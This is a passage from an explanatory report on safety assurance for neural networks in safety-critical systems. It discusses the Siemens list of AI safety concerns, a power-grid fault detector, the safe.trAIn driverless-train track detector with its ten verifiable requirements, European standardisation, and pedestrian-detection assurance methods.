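| 2, 3 | Lack of data understanding | Procedural | System |
| 2 | Discriminative data bias | Socio-technical | System |
| 2 | Harm to users' data privacy | Socio-technical | System |
| 2 | Incorrect data labels | Technical | System |
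| 2 | Data poisoning | Technical | System |
| 2 | Insufficient data representation | Technical | System |
| 2 | Problems of synthetic data | Technical | System |
| 2 | Inappropriate data splitting | Procedural | System |
| 3 | Over- and underfitting | Technical | System |
| 3 | Lack of explainability | Socio-technical | System |
| 3 | Unreliability in corner cases | Technical | System |
| 3 | Lack of robustness | Technical | System |
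| 3 | Uncertainty concerns | Technical | System |
| 4 | Operational data issues | Technical | Application |
| 5 | Data drift | Technical | System |
| 5 | Concept drift | Technical | System |

Data poisoning is an attack that adds malicious examples to the training data. An overfitted network has adapted so closely to its training data that it does badly on new examples, while an underfitted network has not learned enough from its training data. Corner cases are rare or ambiguous inputs. Data drift is what Bosch's list calls distributional shift over time. In concept drift, the relationship between input and correct answer changes, so the same measurements may call for a different answer than before.

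About half of the list resembles material in the Bosch papers. The biggest addition is a group of decisions made before a network is trained, such as how much to automate, what hardware to buy and how much to show the user. Some of these, such as missing documentation, do not directly cause bad output, so they fit the paper's definition as poorly as leaked test images fit Bosch's.

### When to act, how, and who should do it

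The last two columns and the stage numbers are the three axes of the paper's classification. Each answers a practical question about a concern.

The life-cycle stage shows when to act, but one bad result can have causes at several stages. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of standard object detectors that recognise light-skinned pedestrians better than dark-skinned ones. The cause may be biased training data, which enters during data collection or preparation. It may also be the loss function or the performance metric, which developers choose later. A team that checks only its data could miss a problem with the loss function or metric.

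A concern's mode indicates how developers should address it. They can measure a technical concern and often treat it automatically. They can also measure a socio-technical concern, but people first have to agree on what they value. Fairness, for example, has several incompatible definitions. A procedural concern comes from what people do during development. Developers can't quantify it, so they explain their decisions in writing.

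The level shows who should act. The system level covers the AI software, and the AI developer is mainly responsible for it. The application level also covers the hardware and the surroundings, and needs a wider group that includes experts in the field where the system will be used.

Overfitting is easy to classify as a technical, system-level concern that arises at stage 3, modelling. The AI developer can handle it alone, first comparing the network's performance on the training data with its performance on separate validation data. If the gap is large, the developer can use regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting every detail of its examples.

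An inappropriate degree of automation is a very different concern, procedural and at the application level, and it belongs to stages 1, 4 and 5. In the power-grid project, somebody has to decide whether the network may disconnect a line by itself or should only alert an operator. Test scores can't settle this, because it depends on what happens when a line is disconnected by mistake, how quickly operators react, and how much damage a missed fault can do. The group that decides therefore needs people who know the grid. It also has to revisit the decision at deployment and again during operation, when operators may have started to approve every alarm without looking.

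Of the 24 concerns on the list, eleven are technical, ten are procedural and three are socio-technical. Measurements can therefore support a good part of an assurance case, but the evidence for the ten procedural concerns will mostly be written reasoning.

### From the list to a written record

The process follows ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, and developers go through it at every stage of the life cycle.

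The stage numbers first narrow the list to seven concerns during scoping, eleven during data collection and preparation, nine during modelling, six at deployment and seven in operation. A team of domain experts and data scientists then decides which of these matter for the particular system, based on its learning method and use. For example, a system that predicts when a machine will need maintenance raises fewer questions about discrimination than one that ranks job applicants.

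The team has to write down a reason for every concern it keeps or drops. Dropping a concern is probably the riskiest decision in the process, because nobody will test for it afterwards. If the reason is written down, an auditor can challenge it and the developers can notice when it stops being true. For example, "We use no personal data" would stop being true if somebody added the electricity consumption of individual households. In an assurance case, each reason is a claim, and the household data would be a defeater for the claim that no personal data is used.

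For each remaining concern, the team chooses a metric and an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of missed faults. The criterion should reflect the consequences of an error, which are usually worse for a missed illness than for a misjudged job application. For procedural concerns, the person responsible documents and justifies the decisions, and a second person checks the document.

Schnitzer and colleagues say that the criteria also depend on technical limitations. This is realistic, but if a team sets a criterion at whatever its network can achieve, meeting it is no evidence of safety.

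When a concern fails its criterion, the team looks for a remedy and assesses the concern again. It also has to repeat earlier assessments, because a remedy for one concern can make another worse. The loop ends when the system meets all the criteria or the team concludes that it cannot. In the second case, the developers receive a warning and have to add further safeguards, but the paper doesn't say that they have to stop. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, is stricter. According to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, the Act doesn't allow a provider to put a system on the market if the overall remaining risk is unacceptable.

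### The power-grid case

A high-impedance ground fault occurs when a live conductor connects to the ground through something that conducts poorly, such as dry soil or a tree. Very little current flows, so even specialists find these faults hard to recognise. The Siemens project uses a deep neural network to detect them from measurements of voltage and current over time. If it detects one, an alarm goes to a person, who decides what to do.

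Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the process through interviews instead of running it alongside the project's development. They interviewed the lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totalling four hours, and worked through four concerns from different parts of the life cycle.

The team ruled out the first hazard, discriminative data bias. The network learns only from voltage and current, with no data about people, so they saw no way for it to treat groups of people differently. They recorded this reason and did no further analysis of the hazard. The reason is fairly good, but having it in writing helps because a reviewer can question it. A reviewer could reply that if most recordings came from one region's grid, the network might miss more faults elsewhere, and the people living there would bear more of the fire risk. The team could answer that this belongs under "insufficient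 data representation", but either way someone would have considered the problem.

The second concern was lack of robustness to manipulated or noisy measurements. The team considered deliberate manipulation extremely unlikely, because an attacker would need great effort to create false data and get it into the system. The paper gives no further evidence for this judgement. Ordinary noise, however, was a real problem. To assess it, data scientists and domain experts would make altered copies of the recordings, mainly by simulation, and compare the network's performance on the altered and original versions. If performance dropped by more than a set limit, they would retrain the network with altered recordings added.

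As with Bosch's manipulated images, such retraining can make a network worse on ordinary data, which researchers call the robustness-accuracy trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network finds 95% of faults in clean recordings and 80% in noisy ones, and that the team tolerates a drop of ten percentage points. The network fails because the drop is 15 points. After retraining it finds 90% and 86%, so it passes with a drop of four points, but it would now fail any criterion that requires at least 92% on clean recordings. Retraining could also result in 82% and 78%, which would pass with the same four-point drop even though the network had become worse on both kinds of recording. A limit on the drop is therefore nearly useless without a minimum for performance itself, and Schnitzer and colleagues are right to have the team check overall performance again after retraining.

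The simulated recordings could also introduce a domain mismatch. The list covers this under "problems of synthetic data", but assigns that entry only to the data stage, while it places robustness in the modelling stage. A team that followed the stages strictly would finish considering the problems of synthetic data before it started to use more of it.

The third concern was transparency to end users. The team considered it relevant because the network is a black box and its alarm could lead somebody to shut down part of the grid. They saw no workable way to measure transparency, so they chose a dashboard that shows the operator the measurements each alarm is based on.

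The dashboard is useful, but only to a limited extent. According to the paper, domain experts find these faults hard to identify, so an expert who looks at the curves may be no better able to tell whether the alarm is right. When the network misses a fault, no alarm prompts anyone to look at the curves. The dashboard therefore mainly protects against unnecessary shutdowns, not against the missed faults that can cause wildfires.

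The last concern was data drift. Grids differ in size and location, and temperature and humidity affect the measurements, so a network that works in one place may do worse in another. Climate change could have a similar effect more slowly. The team planned to retrain the network with local data before using it in a new grid. They would then compare recent measurements with the training data at fixed intervals and respond to any significant difference with countermeasures such as retraining. The paper doesn't specify how often to compare or what counts as significant. The comparison also covers only the inputs, so it could miss concept drift, in which similar measurements come to mean something else.

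The list also classifies data drift too narrowly, and should assign it to earlier stages as well as stage 5. With stage 5 alone, a team that filters strictly by stage would first consider drift after release. The paper recommends preparing for foreseeable changes during development, which is clearly right, since the team can still collect recordings from other climates then.

### How strong the evidence is

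Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the case showed the framework's effectiveness. It is hard to agree on the basis of four hours of conversation.

The paper assumes that the network fails the noise test and leaves open whether retraining would help. Nobody retrained a network, set a threshold or measured an error rate.

There was also no comparison group. Engineers working without the list might well have thought of noisy measurements and changing weather anyway, since both are familiar problems in signal processing. The other 20 entries went untried. One of them, incorrect labels, could be a serious problem here, because faults that specialists can barely recognise are hard to label.

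The interviews took about an hour per concern, which suggests that the workload is manageable. The stages add up to 40 reviews over a whole project, so at the same rate the discussions would take about a working week, and the tests themselves would take much longer.

Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that safety cases also have little empirical support, as do many methods in software and dependability engineering, because convincing experiments are laborious and expensive. But a modest test of a checklist would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same project description, give only one group the list, and compare the concerns each group finds. Schnitzer and colleagues instead went on to develop a more demanding method, which they illustrated on a driverless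 train.

### The European checklist

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have planned a similar public list. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has work that includes standards to support the AI Act. Companies don't have to follow such harmonised standards, but those that do can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements.

BSI's *AI Risk Management* contains a proposal for the standard on risk management, written before the AI Act became law. The proposed standard would have included "check lists for AI risk management", a catalogue of AI-specific risk sources, harms and countermeasures. The lists would have been non-exhaustive and for information only. They would still have gone further than the Siemens list by including countermeasures, which Schnitzer and colleagues hoped to add later.

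The checklists have since moved out of the standard. Work on the standard began on 9 April 2024, according to the project entry in DIN's *AI Risk Management*. AI Standards Hub's *AI Risks*, last updated in January 2025, already lists the checklist as a separate item. The draft standard of May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has no checklists in its table of contents. It has an informative annex of about five pages, which gives examples of hazards and the situations and harms they can lead to but imposes no requirements. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so like the Siemens framework it leaves that decision to each project.

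*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) predicts that the harmonised standards will focus more on conformity assessment procedures than on a vocabulary of risks. The move of the checklists fits this prediction.

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that ticking off long lists of requirements is not enough for AI in safety components, and that developers need an assurance argument for the particular use. They point out that neither the AI Act nor the EU's new Machinery Regulation mentions such arguments. But they also want companies to collect known safety concerns and records of which models work well for which tasks and surroundings, so that each project doesn't have to start from nothing.

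Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the checklist as a technical report still under development in July 2026, with no document number. The risk management standard is also unfinished. The German public can comment on the draft, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), until 11 November 2026, so engineers who miss the checklists can still say so.

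## A driverless regional train: from three concerns to ten checkable requirements

Engineers in the power-grid project had to choose a metric and an acceptance criterion for each safety concern, but the process included little guidance on how to choose them. A concern such as "lack of robustness" is too broad to measure, and a limit on any one measurement is hard to connect to people's safety. In 2024 Schnitzer and colleagues published a method for this step, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, and illustrated it by turning three concerns about one component of a driverless regional train into ten requirements.

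### From a concern to a requirement

The method combines four elements. A list identifies the safety concerns that apply to the system. Metrics show how strongly each concern affects the system, and mitigation measures reduce that effect. A model of the AI life cycle specifies when engineers apply each measure. Verifiable requirements set the standard that the evidence must meet.

A verifiable requirement always has a yes-or-no answer, but it need not include a measurement. To address the concern about poor design choices, such as an unsuitable type of network, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that at least *n* independent experts should approve the developers' written reasons for their choices. The team sets *n* according to how critical the application is.

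Developers go through four steps:

1. They choose the relevant concerns from published lists, such as the 24 entries of the Siemens list, and add any that are missing.
2. They break each concern down into goals for their own system. Fog matters to a regional train, for example, but not to a vehicle inside a factory. They stop when they reach something that a metric can measure.
3. They write one or more verifiable requirements for each goal.
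4. They apply the metrics during development and, where necessary, in operation. As in the power-grid process, they mitigate and measure again until the system passes.

These steps produce a chain of claims for the assurance case. If the evidence meets every requirement for a goal, the developers have reached that goal. Once they have reached every goal for a concern, they claim that the concern is absent. AMLAS, by contrast, derives the evidence from safety goals without assuming any particular weakness of machine learning.

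Developers record all this in a table with one row for each combination of concern, life-cycle stage, requirement, measure and component. A safety engineer can filter the table, for instance to see everything due during data collection. If a concern has no measure in its row, nobody is addressing it yet.

Weiß, Drabek and colleagues report in *safe.trAIn* that the research organisation Fraunhofer made a similar check of the metrics that partners had brought to the train project. Fraunhofer sorted the metrics into trustworthiness, explainability and safety performance, allowing for near-duplicates. Very few dealt with explainability, so it knew where to look for new ones. Such a check finds rows that have no measure, but it doesn't show whether the measures in the other rows are good.

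### A network that finds the track

The train comes from safe.trAIn, a publicly funded German research project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens led its 16 partners, which included research institutes, standards bodies and three TÜV companies, which inspect and certify technical systems. Driverless metros have run for years, but in closed-off surroundings. The project was about regional trains on open lines, where people, fallen trees or landslides can block the track.

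*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, explains that the engineers concentrated on detecting people and large objects on the track. They aimed for a safety case that showed how to proceed, not a complete one. Test runs on a working railway are difficult to arrange, so the engineers planned to gather the evidence in a virtual test field, a simulation of the train's surroundings.

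Schnitzer and colleagues apply their method to a single component, the track detector. This neural network labels each pixel of a camera image 1 if it shows the track and 0 if it doesn't. The system has to locate the track because the train usually doesn't need to brake for a person beside the line. If the network marks the track in the wrong place, the system could classify a person between the rails as safely to one side.

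The usual score for such a network is intersection over union (IoU). It is the number of pixels that both the network and the correct label mark as track, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Suppose the track covers 12 pixels and the network marks 12 pixels, 9 of them correctly. The label and the network together mark 15 different pixels, so the IoU is 9/15, or 0.6. A perfect match scores 1. Several of the requirements use the mean IoU over a set of images as their performance indicator (PI).

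IoU treats missing track and extra track alike. A network that marks 9 of the 12 track pixels and nothing else scores 9/12, or 0.75. A network that marks all 12 and 4 pixels of the ground beside them scores 12/16, which is also 0.75. But missing track can make the system overlook a person on it, while extra track mostly causes needless braking. Recall, the share of the real track that a network finds, would be 0.75 for the first network and 1 for the second. Schnitzer and colleagues reject recall for this component because engineers would have to calculate it separately for each pixel. This is a weak reason, since they could add up the pixels over a whole image, as they do for IoU.

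The table lists the ten requirements. Schnitzer and colleagues chose these three concerns because they considered them especially critical for the track detector.

| Concern | Goal | Requirement | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccurate labels | A sound labelling process | Labelling follows quality guidelines | Documents on the process |
| Inaccurate labels | A sound labelling process | Annotators take a test on the guidelines | Test results |
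| Inaccurate labels | Checked labels, and a known effect of errors | People review more than *x*% of the labels | Review report |
| Inaccurate labels | Checked labels, and a known effect of errors | Training on inaccurate labels changes performance by no more than a set limit | Comparison of two networks |
| Inaccurate labels | Automatic detection of wrong labels | Developers correct or remove every suspicious image | Confident learning |
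| Synthetic data | Similar performance on real and synthetic images | The mean scores differ by no more than a set limit | Performance test |
| Synthetic data | Similar internal processing of both | The activation patterns differ by no more than a set limit | Neural activation patterns |
| Lack of robustness | A reason to leave out deliberate attacks | Experts approve the argument | The written argument |
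| Lack of robustness | Robustness in the conditions listed in the ODD | The score reaches a minimum in each condition | Tests on altered images |
| Lack of robustness | No unknown weaknesses | The score reaches a minimum on newly found difficult images | Counterfactual analysis |

### Inaccurate labels

Schnitzer and colleagues worry more about systematic labelling errors than about random ones. For example, one annotator may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track. The labelling guidelines therefore have to define exactly what counts as track, and the annotators have to know them. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest modelling the labelling procedure on those used for image collections such as ImageNet and COCO. If several people do the labelling, one should annotate and another should review the labels independently.

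Checking every label would take too long, so the next requirement is that people review and correct more than *x*% of them. This is too easy to meet because it sets no limit on errors. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 of 10,000 images and find wrong labels on 300. If *x* is 15, the developers pass because 20% of the images were reviewed. But about 1,200 of the other 8,000 images probably have wrong labels too. A limit on the error rate in the reviewed sample would be more useful.

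The developers also test how much wrong labels matter. They train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on labels into which they have deliberately put errors. They then run both on separate test images with accurate labels. The requirement is

|PI(trained on accurate labels) − PI(trained on inaccurate labels)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a limit that the team has set beforehand. The result carries over to the network on the train only if that network has the same architecture and training set-up, as Schnitzer and colleagues point out. It also depends on which errors the developers put in. If they shift the edges of the track at random by a few pixels, a small difference doesn't show that the network would cope with annotators who always leave out track in the shade.

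Confident learning looks for wrong labels automatically. An independent model predicts the label of each pixel, and the method flags pixels where the model confidently predicts a different label from the annotator's. Suppose the model gives "track" an average probability of 90% across the pixels that annotators labelled as track. A pixel labelled "not track" is then probably a mistake if the model gives "track" a probability of at least 90% there. Engineers can count these cases to estimate the joint distribution of true and recorded labels, which shows how often each true label is recorded as each possible label. For the train, each image gets a score for how accurate its labels seem, and developers correct or remove every image below a threshold.

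This method finds isolated mistakes more easily than consistent ones. If the independent model was trained on labels from the same annotators, it will probably reproduce their systematic errors, such as always leaving out shaded track. It may well miss these errors, which worry Schnitzer and colleagues most. Correcting the labels of suspicious images is also safer than removing the images, because the model's output may differ from a correct label when an image is unusual, such as one of a snow-covered line, and removing such images would make the training data less varied.

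### Synthetic images

Accidents on the railway are rare and nobody can stage them, so developers supplement real pictures with simulated, altered or computer-generated ones. A network may behave differently on these than on real pictures, a difference that engineers call the reality gap. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel is not feasible, so Schnitzer and colleagues compare what the network does with them. For performance, the requirement is

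|PI(real) − PI(synthetic)| ≤ ε.

They don't consider this sufficient on its own, because the result depends heavily on which two sets of images the developers compare. The other requirement therefore concerns what happens inside the network. When it processes an image, each of its artificial neurons produces a number, its activation. The activations in a layer form a neural activation pattern, and a large set of images gives a distribution of such patterns. If Δ measures the distance between two distributions, the requirement is

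Δ(patterns for real images, patterns for synthetic images) ≤ ε.

For example, a neuron might respond strongly to 10% of the real images and 60% of the synthetic ones. It could be reacting to something that exists only in the simulation, such as unnaturally sharp edges, or to fog, if the synthetic images contain more of it. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require both sets to contain the same proportions of weather conditions, objects and other visible features.

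The ten requirements come without thresholds or measured values, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the track detector has a mean IoU of 0.91 on real images and 0.94 on synthetic ones, and the team allows a difference of at most 0.02. The difference is 0.03, so the detector fails. The team retrains it with more real images, and it then scores 0.925 on real images and 0.94 on synthetic ones. The difference is now 0.015, so the detector passes.

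This pass could hide a large difference at night. Suppose 90% of the real images show daylight, with a mean score of 0.95, and 10% show night, with a mean of 0.70. The overall mean is 0.925. If the synthetic images score 0.94 by day and by night, the overall difference is 0.015, within the limit of 0.02, but the difference at night is 0.24, twelve times the limit. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) warns that average scores can hide rare situations in which a function is consistently poor. The team would have to apply the limit to day and night separately.

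The number of images matters too. If the scores of single images have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each set holds 100 independent images, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.028. The true difference could then be 0.04 when the measured difference is 0.015. With 10,000 images in each set, the margin falls to about 0.003 and the pass is clear. Frames from the same video resemble each other, so they count for much less than the same number of independent images. Schnitzer and colleagues ask for enough images to make the results statistically significant, but they do so in a remark after the case study, not in a requirement.

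### Lack of robustness

Schnitzer and colleagues use the ISO/IEC definition of robustness, which requires a system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so they split the concern into deliberate attacks, natural conditions the developers can list, and conditions nobody has thought of.

They take the natural conditions from the ODD: sensor noise, difficult lighting, bad weather, objects that partly hide the track, geometrical distortions, and outside effects on the camera such as dust or droplets on the lens. Real pictures of all of these are scarce, so developers alter ordinary ones, for instance by changing brightness and contrast. If *D*ᵢ is the set of images for condition *i*, the requirement is

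PI(*D*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ for every condition *i*.

The team sets each minimum *v*ᵢ according to how likely and how severe the condition is. This is probably the best of the ten requirements, because a good score in sunshine can't make up for a bad one in fog. But the detector could pass in fog and with a dirty lens separately, and still lose the track when both occur together. The altered pictures are also synthetic, so the evidence is only as good as the developers' argument that they resemble real ones.

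To find conditions missing from the list, the developers carry out what Schnitzer and colleagues call a counterfactual analysis. They search for new conditions that make the network perform worse, collect images of them and set a minimum score for these as well. The goal is a search that "has shown no unknown weaknesses", but reaching the minimum score shows only that the network performs well enough in the conditions the developers found.

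For deliberate attacks, the goal is to argue that the track detector doesn't need to withstand them. The requirement is that experts in safety, AI and railways approve this argument. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that the detector doesn't need to withstand attacks because the project's risk analysis rated their likelihood as negligible, and because even researchers question the benefit of testing and hardening networks against them.

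The low likelihood is the better reason. It is much easier for somebody who wants to harm a train to put an obstacle on the rails than to design a pattern that fools its camera. But the paper doesn't include the risk analysis, so readers can't check the judgement. Past experience is also a poor guide to deliberate acts, which could become much more common once somebody publishes a working attack.

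The doubt about testing is weaker. Schnitzer and colleagues support it with a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke a well-known defence that people had trusted after tests that were too easy. Carlini and Wagner hoped that developers of later defences would use their attacks as a benchmark, so their paper is more an argument for testing than against it. The exclusion may still be right for this train, but it rests almost entirely on the risk analysis, and the team should review it whenever that analysis changes.

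### Who sets the thresholds

Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds to a team of safety, AI and railway experts, and leave the question of how to determine them to future work. They also warn that fixed thresholds could create false confidence, because the effect of a component's score on the whole system may be unclear. They therefore advise the experts to discuss whether the evidence is adequate and record their reasons. This is sensible advice, but it weakens the main attraction of a verifiable requirement, because if a team can choose any threshold, the yes-or-no answer is only as objective as that choice.

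A threshold would mean more if the team could derive it from the hazard. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that the safe.trAIn project considered a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target for the whole system. A demand is a situation in which the train needs the function, such as a person on the track ahead, so the target allows the system to fail in one in a hundred such situations.

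The train's safety also depends on how often people are on the track. The invented assurance case in the first section allowed the train one failure to stop in ten million operating hours. With a 1% failure rate, the detector meets this limit only if people are on the track no more than once in 100,000 hours.

Comparing the system with human drivers doesn't determine the safety target either. Thomas and Conrad note that simply assuming one human error per thousand hours would lead to comparatively high safety targets for the machine. They also cite recent studies in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they had little chance to see the obstacle and react in time. They conclude that engineers need to reconsider how to use the driver as a standard.

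The 1% target also has to cover every part of the perception system, including the cameras, the track detector and the person detector. Suppose the team allots a fifth of it, 0.2%, to the track detector. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this target, the team would need about 1,500 independent, representative scenes without a failure. For the full 1%, about 300 would be enough. Both numbers are manageable compared with the thousand years of driving that a rate per hour can require. But real scenes with people on the track are rare, so most would have to come from the simulator, and the reality gap would apply to those results.

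A network can also fail in these scenes and still have a high mean IoU. On straight, level ground, the image area covered by track beyond a given distance shrinks with the square of that distance. If the camera sees the track from 20 metres onwards, only about 1% of the track's pixels lie beyond 200 metres. A network that misses all the track beyond 200 metres could therefore score 0.99. Yet the detection system in safe.trAIn was supposed to have a range of 600 metres, according to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*.

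A stricter threshold for the mean IoU would not fix this unless it were practically 1. A more useful requirement would specify how often the network must mark the track correctly where a person is standing, at every distance from which the train could still stop. Its threshold would follow from the detector's share of the 1% and would probably have to vary along the route. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), from researchers in York, argues that numerical safety limits have to fit the phase of the journey, such as cruising or approaching a station.

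### Absent or only tolerable

Schnitzer and colleagues want to demonstrate the absence of each concern. This is possible for some concerns. For example, problems with synthetic images cannot arise if developers use no synthetic images. But developers can only reduce a lack of explainability, using tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer.

Most of the ten requirements likewise limit a concern without ruling it out. For example, a limit of 0.02 on the difference between real and synthetic scores permits a reality gap of up to 0.02. If a network meets that limit, it is therefore more accurate to call the concern "tolerable" than "absent". Calling it tolerable also demands more of the developers, who must explain why a gap of that size is acceptable.

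In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, a follow-up paper on the project, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) write both about demonstrating the absence of all concerns and about showing that developers have "sufficiently mitigated" them. The second description fits their material much better.

The project's own safety report went further in this direction with an extra section, numbered 2½, on the uncertainties typical of machine learning, according to Ralf Röhrig of TÜV Rheinland, one of the three TÜV partners (Röhrig (2025), *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*). The section deals especially with dangerous malfunctions that engineers found in tests but couldn't remove, often because they couldn't change the training in a targeted way without causing side effects elsewhere. A reviewer of such a section can see the remaining weaknesses, which a claim that the concern is absent would hide, and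 judge whether the rest of the system makes up for them.

The method gives no estimate of the probability of harm, and Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge another limit. When developers break a concern down into goals, the goals together may not cover the whole concern. For example, annotators could follow the guidelines, pass the test and have their work reviewed, yet still produce wrong labels because the guidelines define the track badly. Schnitzer and colleagues note that every assurance case built from the top down has this problem, and they don't claim that their requirements are enough to rule out the three concerns.

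### What the project could show by the end

Zeller and Schnitzer's paper covers all 22 entries in the list that the project used. The project's list is the Siemens list with small changes. It drops the entries on privacy, data poisoning and an inappropriate degree of automation, and adds one on integration, meaning mistakes in building the network into the rest of the software. Leaving out data poisoning fits the decision to leave out deliberate attacks, but it needs its own justification, because someone can tamper with training data without going near the train.

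For 17 of the 22 concerns, Zeller and Schnitzer name methods they consider suitable. Reviews and documents cover concerns such as poor design choices. For hardware problems, engineers run the network on the actual computer and check that it responds quickly enough. For problems with operational data, they can run the system on a normal train in "shadow mode", where it processes the camera images but does not affect the driving. The paper gives no thresholds or test results for these concerns, so it does not show that the obstacle detector passed these checks.

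They call concept drift irrelevant because a human "will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". This is fair for people, but clothing, vehicles and the line's surroundings will change, and these changes count as data drift.

For the remaining four concerns, the project could not demonstrate mitigation:

- **Synthetic data:** the team had the argument from the Landscape paper, but could not show that the reality gap was small enough. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that has done so.
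- **Corner cases:** the team lacked methods for finding the rare situations within the ODD, and a reliable way to detect unfamiliar scenes during operation.
- **Uncertainty:** the project did not work on it.
- **Data drift:** the literature offers monitoring methods, but nobody had applied them to this train.

An engineer could see these gaps at a glance in the table, which is a point in the method's favour. The gap on synthetic data is the most serious. The project tested its system largely in simulation, and the robustness requirement for fog or bad lighting relies on altered pictures. Until someone shows that such pictures can stand in for real ones, the test results for several other concerns are also in doubt. This dependence is easy to miss because the table gives each concern its own row.

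TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD both assessed the project's example safety case. Both had worked on the project, and TÜV Rheinland had led the work on requirements, but their assessments were still critical. Röhrig writes that the project could not fully prove that its measures were effective. He found the reasoning unconvincing on the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, on the highlighted images meant to explain the network's decisions, and on whether the tests were representative and statistically significant. He attributes this partly to limited resources and data. Test data had arrived late, so the safety case was finished only near the end of the project.

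Röhrig reports that the train's obstacle detection was also not yet good enough for its intended use in first tests, and that it was unclear whether combining the individual detectors improved overall performance. TÜV NORD adds that the system did not reach the required range of 600 metres. Neither source publishes a detection rate, so readers cannot tell how far the system was from the 1% target.

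Both assessors found that the project never examined whether the software tools used to train the network were fit for purpose. An error in such a tool can introduce an error into the network that is hard to discover. The list of concerns has no specific entry for this gap, though developers could file it under design choices or documentation.

Both assessors nevertheless consider the general approach suitable, provided that developers carry it out more completely and thoroughly. Their opinion is encouraging for the Landscape method, but the method has yet to produce a convincing safety case. The assessors also say that machine learning changes their own work, because they can rely less on checking a system against fixed rules and have to judge each case individually. One group of experts will therefore judge the thresholds that another group chose.

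Rail standards offer little support. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, advises against AI and machine learning at all four safety integrity levels, the standard's grades for safety functions. Developers can deviate from this advice, but according to Röhrig they must justify doing so for their particular application and prove that their measures work. The project did lead to two published German specifications, one on terminology and one on describing a railway's ODD (Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues, 2026, *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn*).

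Another German project has chosen an easier task. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* describes two prototype trains that are meant to drive themselves between stations and sidings, without passengers and at no more than 40 km/h. At that speed a train needs roughly a ninth of the braking distance it needs at 120 km/h, so its detector can have a much shorter range.

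## Pedestrian detection: what each kind of evidence can show

Developers who must show that a pedestrian detector is safe enough can organise their evidence in two ways. They can start from known weaknesses and collect evidence on each, as engineers did for the train's track detector. Or they can follow the steps of development, from requirements to deployment, and argue at each step that they did the work well enough. Researchers have worked out both approaches for pedestrian detection, so the concerns that each one reveals can be compared.

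### Starting from known weaknesses

The German project KI Absicherung ("Safe AI for Automated Driving") started from the weaknesses of neural networks. In one of the project's papers, Schwalbe and colleagues (2020) name four insufficiencies: people can't see how the networks reach an answer, the networks may perform poorly, their internal logic may be wrong, and their answers may be unstable. They collect measures to counter these when building the network, when testing it and in the rest of the vehicle. Using a pedestrian detector as their example, they then argue that the measures together make the remaining risk small enough.

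Each measure has to be linked to the insufficiency it reduces. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) sorts insufficiencies into five categories and proposes safety mechanisms and metrics, but leaves a concrete link between mechanisms and insufficiencies to future work. A causal model can provide this link. Burton, Mock and colleagues described one informally in a book chapter on perception, and Burton developed it further in 2022.

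Burton's model resembles the chain in ISO 21448, which leads from a weakness in the network to an error such as a missed pedestrian. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing, such as a plausibility check, doesn't compensate for it. Burton adds exacerbating factors, which make safety measures less effective. One such factor, lack of explainability, doesn't fit well into the Bosch engineers' chain.

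Burton uses the model for an analysis similar to FMEA. The table shows four rows from this analysis for a pedestrian detector, with the metric for each measure in brackets.

| Error | Weakness | Measure during development | Measure in operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong classification | Unreliable confidence values | Rescaling the values (remaining error rate) | None |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Training on manipulated images (robustness to altered images) | Robustness certificates (size of change they cover) |
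| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Balanced training set (coverage of the ODD) | Comparison with another sensor (share of errors caught) |
| False alarm | Poor generalisation after the world has changed | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (share of errors caught) |

If nothing can catch an error during operation, the measures during development have to be correspondingly better. Burton gives missed pedestrians as a possible example, whereas later processing may filter out many false alarms. Developers could then accept more false alarms from the network in exchange for fewer misses.

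### Following the development process

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* sets out a method with six stages that follow the development process. At the end of each stage, the team uses the evidence it has just produced to fill in a template for part of the safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) present a later version in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

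Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of the method by people other than its authors, and they published the software, the data and the whole safety case. SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and if it finds one, the car brakes.

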